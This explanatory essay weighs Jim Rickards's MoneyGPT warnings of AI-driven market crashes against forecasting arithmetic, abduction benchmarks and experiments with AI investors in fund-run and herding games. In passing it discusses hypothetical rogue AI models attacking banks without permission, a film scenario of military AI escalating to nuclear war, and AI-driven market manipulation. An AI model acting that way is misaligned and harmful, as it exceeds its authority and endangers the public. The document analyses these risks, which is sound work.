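Rickards told Makori that financial panics happen every seven or eight years. If the chance of one is 1 in 8 each year, someone who knows nothing about finance and predicts a panic without giving a date has a 49 percent chance of being right within five years and 74 percent within ten. Being right eventually is therefore poor evidence of skill, especially when the forecaster's publisher lists only the successes.

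By the same arithmetic, the lack of an AI-driven crash so far is only weak evidence against *MoneyGPT*, so it is unfair to criticize Rickards on that basis. Suppose he believes that AI has doubled the annual risk of a crash from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4, and a reader thinks he is as likely to be right as wrong. The chance of a year without a crash is 75 percent if he is right and 87.5 percent if the risk hasn't changed. After two such years, roughly the time since the book came out, the reader should still give him a 42 percent chance of being right.

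Rickards makes a similar defence using an avalanche analogy. As Anderson (2019) retells it in *Jim Rickards: CIA Shill Who Cries Wolf?*, a climber can see that a slope is unstable without knowing when the snow will slide, and people would be foolish to walk up it in the meantime. Anderson, who works for a bullion dealer, finds this convincing, though he concedes that Rickards may also be a "broken-clock" salesman.

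The comparison with avalanche forecasters is fair up to a point, but Rickards's warnings are harder to check. Avalanche forecasters publish a danger rating each day, so over a few winters anyone can check whether more slides happen on the days they rate as dangerous. Rickards rarely gives odds, though he can when pressed. He told Makori there was a 60 or 65 percent chance that the Trump administration would revalue America's gold reserves, which people will be able to check by January 2029. The consequences of heeding a warning also differ, since a skier loses a day on one slope, while an investor who sells everything may lose years of growth. Rickards usually advises holding about a tenth of one's money in gold, which puts much less growth at risk.

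### Newsletters and the AI bubble

Paradigm sells subscriptions, and a warning tied to a specific date gives hesitant customers much more reason to buy now than a forecast that the market will probably be fine this year. In April 2026, Paradigm told savers that "the window to reposition" might be closing. If nothing happens on the predicted date, some subscribers will leave, but the next advertisement can reach people who never saw the last one.

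The people who spread the gold forecasts have a similar interest. Maharrey and Anderson both work for bullion dealers, and Makori interviewed Rickards for Miles Franklin Media, which another dealer owns. None of this shows that Rickards is insincere, but it is a good reason to give the book and the long interviews more weight than the advertisements, especially since it isn't clear how much of the wording in Paradigm's releases is his own.

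The April 2026 promotion was for a video called "The AI Meltdown Is Coming", which makes a different claim from the book. In *MoneyGPT*, AI systems do the trading, and their selling could wreck a market even if it contained no AI companies. In the video, Rickards argues that AI companies are overpriced. He describes one firm with $1.4 trillion in financial ties to other AI companies as the weak point, and in GlobeNewswire's *The AI Crash Won't Stay in Silicon Valley* (2026) he adds that American growth has come to depend on AI spending. Human traders could cause a crash in AI shares on their own. Falling AI shares could also set off the selling programs, but a crash wouldn't confirm the book's claim unless someone showed that AI systems had driven the selling.

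Rickards also attached dates to this warning. The first was 29 April 2026, when companies linked to the unnamed firm would report earnings. By June the date was 29 July, when Meta was due to report, and *What Do Insiders Know That Public Investors Don't?* compared the moment with the end of Japan's boom in 1989. The Nasdaq closed at a record high on 2 June. The Dow did the same a week after the July date, according to Kitco News' *Gold, silver prices surge highs as yields ease* (2026), and the S&P 500 did so on 13 August. Paradigm kept promoting the warning afterwards, with a note that Rickards offered it as "his analysis rather than a certainty".

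Many other people worry about an AI bubble. Paradigm's June release cites an estimate by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman that a repeat of the technology crash of the early 2000s would wipe out about $33 trillion, but the estimate doesn't cover how likely such a crash is. Technology shares fell in September 2026 after leaders of AI companies gave safety warnings, and shares fell again in November because of doubts about AI spending. The market recovered both times. Reuters reported in September that the S&P 500 was trading at just under 19 times expected earnings, its lowest valuation since 2023. That is unusual for a bubble, although much of the recent rise in expected earnings came from AI companies.

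## The response from AI-risk and financial-stability researchers

People who work on severe risks from advanced AI seem to have ignored *MoneyGPT*. Web searches for the title and Rickards's name found no discussion of it in AI-safety newsletters, in arXiv papers, or on LessWrong or the EA Forum, where much of the debate about these risks takes place. General web searches often miss forum comments and paywalled newsletters, so a few people may have mentioned the book, but a long review with many replies would probably have turned up.

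These researchers were familiar with the subject. An older LessWrong post, *Artificial intelligence and the stability of markets*, warns that the qualities that make AI useful for supervising individual banks could also destabilise the whole system. A survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause a global financial meltdown within a decade or two, and gave trading systems with too little oversight as an example. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how smaller harms from AI could build up into a catastrophe. In its scenario, markets already weakened by AI-driven manipulation collapse after a cyberattack on power grids across three continents.

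In that work, a crash is one of several risks or a step towards something worse, while Rickards makes it his main subject. This may be why no researchers engaged with the book, though its technical errors and his newsletter business probably also discouraged them.

### Ordinary systems and superintelligence

Rickards and the people who worry about accumulating harms agree that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, but they disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. An early British description of Rickards's book presented it as a guide to making money with tools like ChatGPT and said it would bust the myths behind "all the usual doomsday predictions" about superintelligence. The audiobook's description puts much more weight on the danger to the financial order and reflects the contents more accurately.

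Rickards takes his case against superintelligence from Erik Larson, a specialist in language software who published *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Larson argues that real intelligence needs deduction, induction and abduction (informed guessing), and that the first two can't substitute for the third. Building such intelligence would therefore require a theory of abduction, which nobody has produced. In the passage Rickards quotes, Larson concludes that "we are not on a path to artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

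The assumption that engineers have to understand a skill before a machine can have it is doubtful. Language models learned to write grammatical English although nobody gave them a complete theory of grammar. In 2026, Larson conceded in *After AI* that Anthropic had "impressively" answered the hard language questions he had set as challenges in his earlier book. He called the advance a "quantum jump" but complained that it had taught us nothing interesting about how people think. If so, the models gained the ability without anyone first having a theory of it.

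Larson is still a sceptic. His example is flawed because Anthropic's models may have seen the questions before, since he says the company had also taken his book as training material.

### How well models guess in 2026

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of abduction problems. The models were good at recognising an explanation but much worse at producing one. On a set of everyday situations, they picked the better of the offered explanations about 84 percent of the time on average, but when they wrote their own, a grading model accepted only 38 percent.

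Rickards says that abduction is how detectives solve crimes without witnesses, and one of the puzzle sets consists of detective mysteries. The best model chose the right answer 73 percent of the time. Del and Fishel, who compiled the puzzles in 2023, found that people solve just under half of them. The model's score is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers can't do abduction at all.

The models did badly when the evidence arrived in stages. In one test, they had to name the hackers behind an attack as new clues arrived over four to six turns. The model gave the same name at every turn in 78.5 percent of 400 attempts, and it moved from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only seven attempts. This is worrying for anyone who wants AI to watch for missile launches, because an officer in Petrov's position has to be able to drop a first impression.

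These scores probably understate what AI could do by late 2026. Salimi and colleagues didn't test the strongest public models, and in the tests with staged evidence they turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning. They also left out problem sets that current models had already mastered.

Other researchers found similar weaknesses. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, secretly changed the rules of small formal systems and asked models to work out what had happened. The models often noticed a change but struggled to identify which rule was different. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey by a team that overlaps with Salimi's, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models is still at an early stage.

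However, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. A finished proof is deduction, but finding one usually takes good guesses about which route to try. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Rickards's claim, that models are unreliable at abduction, especially when they need to revise an earlier conclusion, but not the claim that they can never do it.

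### Keeping people in nuclear decisions

Like Rickards, many people in AI-risk circles want humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, released a short film in which AI in military command systems drives a crisis into nuclear war, a scenario close to Rickards's "flash war". The view is also common among governments. Four days after the book came out, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep this control.

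Some of Rickards's reasons are his own. He thinks a machine can't guess as Petrov did and lacks sympathy. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which, he writes, Kennedy and Khrushchev both chose to de-escalate although neither leader's advisers urged it. Better models would weaken the point about guessing, but they wouldn't remove the worry about speed or the difficulty of knowing what a system will do in an unprecedented crisis.

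### Rickards on rogue AI

For some time after the book came out, Rickards kept to its argument. *Rickards on Existential AI Risks* (Sharp, 2025), an August write-up, is about fake videos and faster market crashes, though its title sounds like something from the AI-risk debate. By July 2026 his emphasis had moved. Although he had said in *MoneyGPT* that malfunction wasn't the danger, in *Tech Bros Run the Marxist Playbook* (Rickards, 2026) he warned that AI systems could disrupt banking, telecommunications and healthcare if they "malfunction or are misused".

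In *The Real AI Threat*, dated 23 September 2026, Rickards (2026) names two threats that "stand out". One is China's use of AI against the United States. He says China has used American models, including Anthropic's Claude, to work out the positions of US Navy ships and has passed the results to Iran. The other is "rogue AI models that work autonomously to attack us on their own".

The rest of the article undercuts that second warning. Rickards calls recent alarms about AI takeover, including an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "panicked propaganda". He suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want expensive regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford, and praises President Trump for resisting it. He never explains how a rogue model would attack anyone, and he ends by calling China "the real enemy".

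The article departs from the book less than its opening suggests. Chapter 4 already discussed hostile states, and Rickards still rejects the possibility of superintelligence, now more firmly. In the book he wrote that machines can only follow set rules, "at least so far", and credited Larson with the argument about abduction. Now he says that superintelligence "can never be achieved" and cites "my own research". The rogue models are new, because they would do something nobody intended.

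Rickards's argument against superintelligence also doesn't refute these warnings. A program that breaks into banks without permission could do great harm without being smarter than people, and Rickards has more reason than most to worry about that because he thinks ordinary systems are the main danger. The suspicion about motives is reasonable, since large companies often benefit from rules that small ones can't afford to follow, but a warning that serves a company's interests can still be true.

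### The economists got there first

Financial-stability researchers had worried about AI well before Rickards wrote about it. A year before *MoneyGPT* was published, Axios reported in *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) that central bankers on both sides of the Atlantic were paying attention, and described trillions of dollars moving in and out of assets as trading algorithms reacted. In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (July 2024), Danielsson and Uthemann wrote that AI could make crises more frequent and more severe, but could also steady the system if the authorities used it well.

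One of their proposals deals with the weakest part of Rickards's argument, his assumption that nobody will buy. Rickards would slow the sellers down, but they want central banks to set up standing facilities that start automatically, so that emergency support could arrive as quickly as the selling.

Danielsson and Uthemann later built a formal model of the problem. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues write in *Ex Machina* that, in this model, AI's speed, skill with information and reliance on common data can make the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt. The model is the best theoretical support for the crowding argument, and it came from economists who had worked on the subject for years. In their review of earlier research, Anand and colleagues credit Danielsson and Uthemann and don't mention Rickards, though academic economists rarely cite popular books.

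Rickards told an interviewer in 2025 that 95 percent of trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was automated and that "trading has been handed over to AI", according to Sharp. These are different claims, since automated trading was common well before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Anand and colleagues' June 2025 draft cites a 2010 source for its figure that algorithmic trading made up more than 70 percent of American share volume.

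Officials also take the risk seriously. In December 2025 a scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, published a report on AI. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the report emphasises AI's substantial benefits but also examines how it could amplify or alter existing risks or create new ones. Crowding is mainly an existing risk that AI could amplify, which fits the Goodreads reviewer's complaint that the disasters Rickards describes could happen without generative AI.

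### An experiment with AI investors

The *Ex Machina* study, which the European Central Bank published in its final form in May 2026, is the closest thing to a test of Rickards's argument. Anand and colleagues asked whether AI agents would start a run on a mutual fund. Thirty investors each choose between redeeming their share for a certain payment of 1 and staying for an uncertain one. Another 20 never redeem. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each departure hurts those who stay. If W investors leave, staying pays

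2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1.

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else leaves, but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do, so the best choice is to do what the others do, as in a bank run. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77.

The researchers used two kinds of AI investor. Some were simple Q-learning programs that learned by trial and error over 500,000 practice rounds. The others were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model, all given the same written description of the game and run with their randomness setting at zero.

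| What the investors face | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the strength of the economy | All leave below a threshold and all stay above it | Some leave and some stay when the economy is middling |
| The fund may also default and pay nothing | All leave even when the economy is strong | Little change |
| Each investor gets a slightly different estimate of the economy | Some leave when they should stay | Mostly act alike, around a common threshold |

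The mass exits under default risk look very much like Rickards's stampede, and they are a mistake because default risk doesn't change the average payment. Anand and colleagues attribute them to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either.

The effect follows from how the programs learn. Each keeps a running score for staying and moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest payment. At θ = 0.9, when all the others leave, staying is worth about 1.18 on average. Two defaults in a row cut a score of 1.18 to 1.06 and then to 0.95, which makes leaving look better. After that, the program stays only when it happens to experiment, which it does less and less often, so the low score is rarely corrected.

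This supports the part of the crowding argument that says programs with the same design can learn the same mistake and all leave together, even without a programming error. It gives less support to the idea that each exit sets off the next. The programs left together mainly because they shared a flaw. In the 2025 draft, a single Q-learning investor also left too early when there was a risk of default, although there were no other investors whose exit could affect it.

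The language-model results are a bigger problem for Rickards, who expects similar systems with similar data to sell together. The investors were copies of the same model with the same data, but they often disagreed. Anand and colleagues examined the reasoning that the copies had written out and found different guesses about what the others would do. Nothing in the instructions favoured one guess over another. In this game, at least, the copies' guesses and choices were more alike when each got slightly different information than when all got the same data.

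Kazinnik, a co-author, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) that language models were safer for stability, though less predictable. She also said that groups of AIs can produce bad results even if each one is "well-behaved". Rickards makes the same point with his example of a stadium crowd.

The game leaves out much of what Rickards describes. Everyone who redeems gets the same price, however late, whereas in a crash the last sellers do worst. The game also has no hackers, false news or bargain hunters. The language model dates from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), a later study of simulated investors, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises, and the same caution applies to this game.

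### Do AI traders follow the herd?

A Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), looks at imitation more directly. It repeats classic herding experiments with language models in place of human traders. In these experiments, a trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding.

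The models relied more on their own clues than people had, and herded less. This counts against the idea that AI traders will panic because others are selling, and suggests that AI advice could prevent some bubbles. However, the models could herd when they were explicitly told to maximise profit and following the others was profitable. A trading firm would almost certainly tell its system to maximise profit, so the herding result may be more realistic.

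Neither experiment tests whether buyers would return after a fall, or whether a halt in trading would help. Anand and colleagues still suggest circuit breakers as a possible safeguard in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of their study. The Q-learning results partly support Rickards's doubts about halts, because a pause wouldn't change what those programs had already learned. It would, however, give people time to switch them off.
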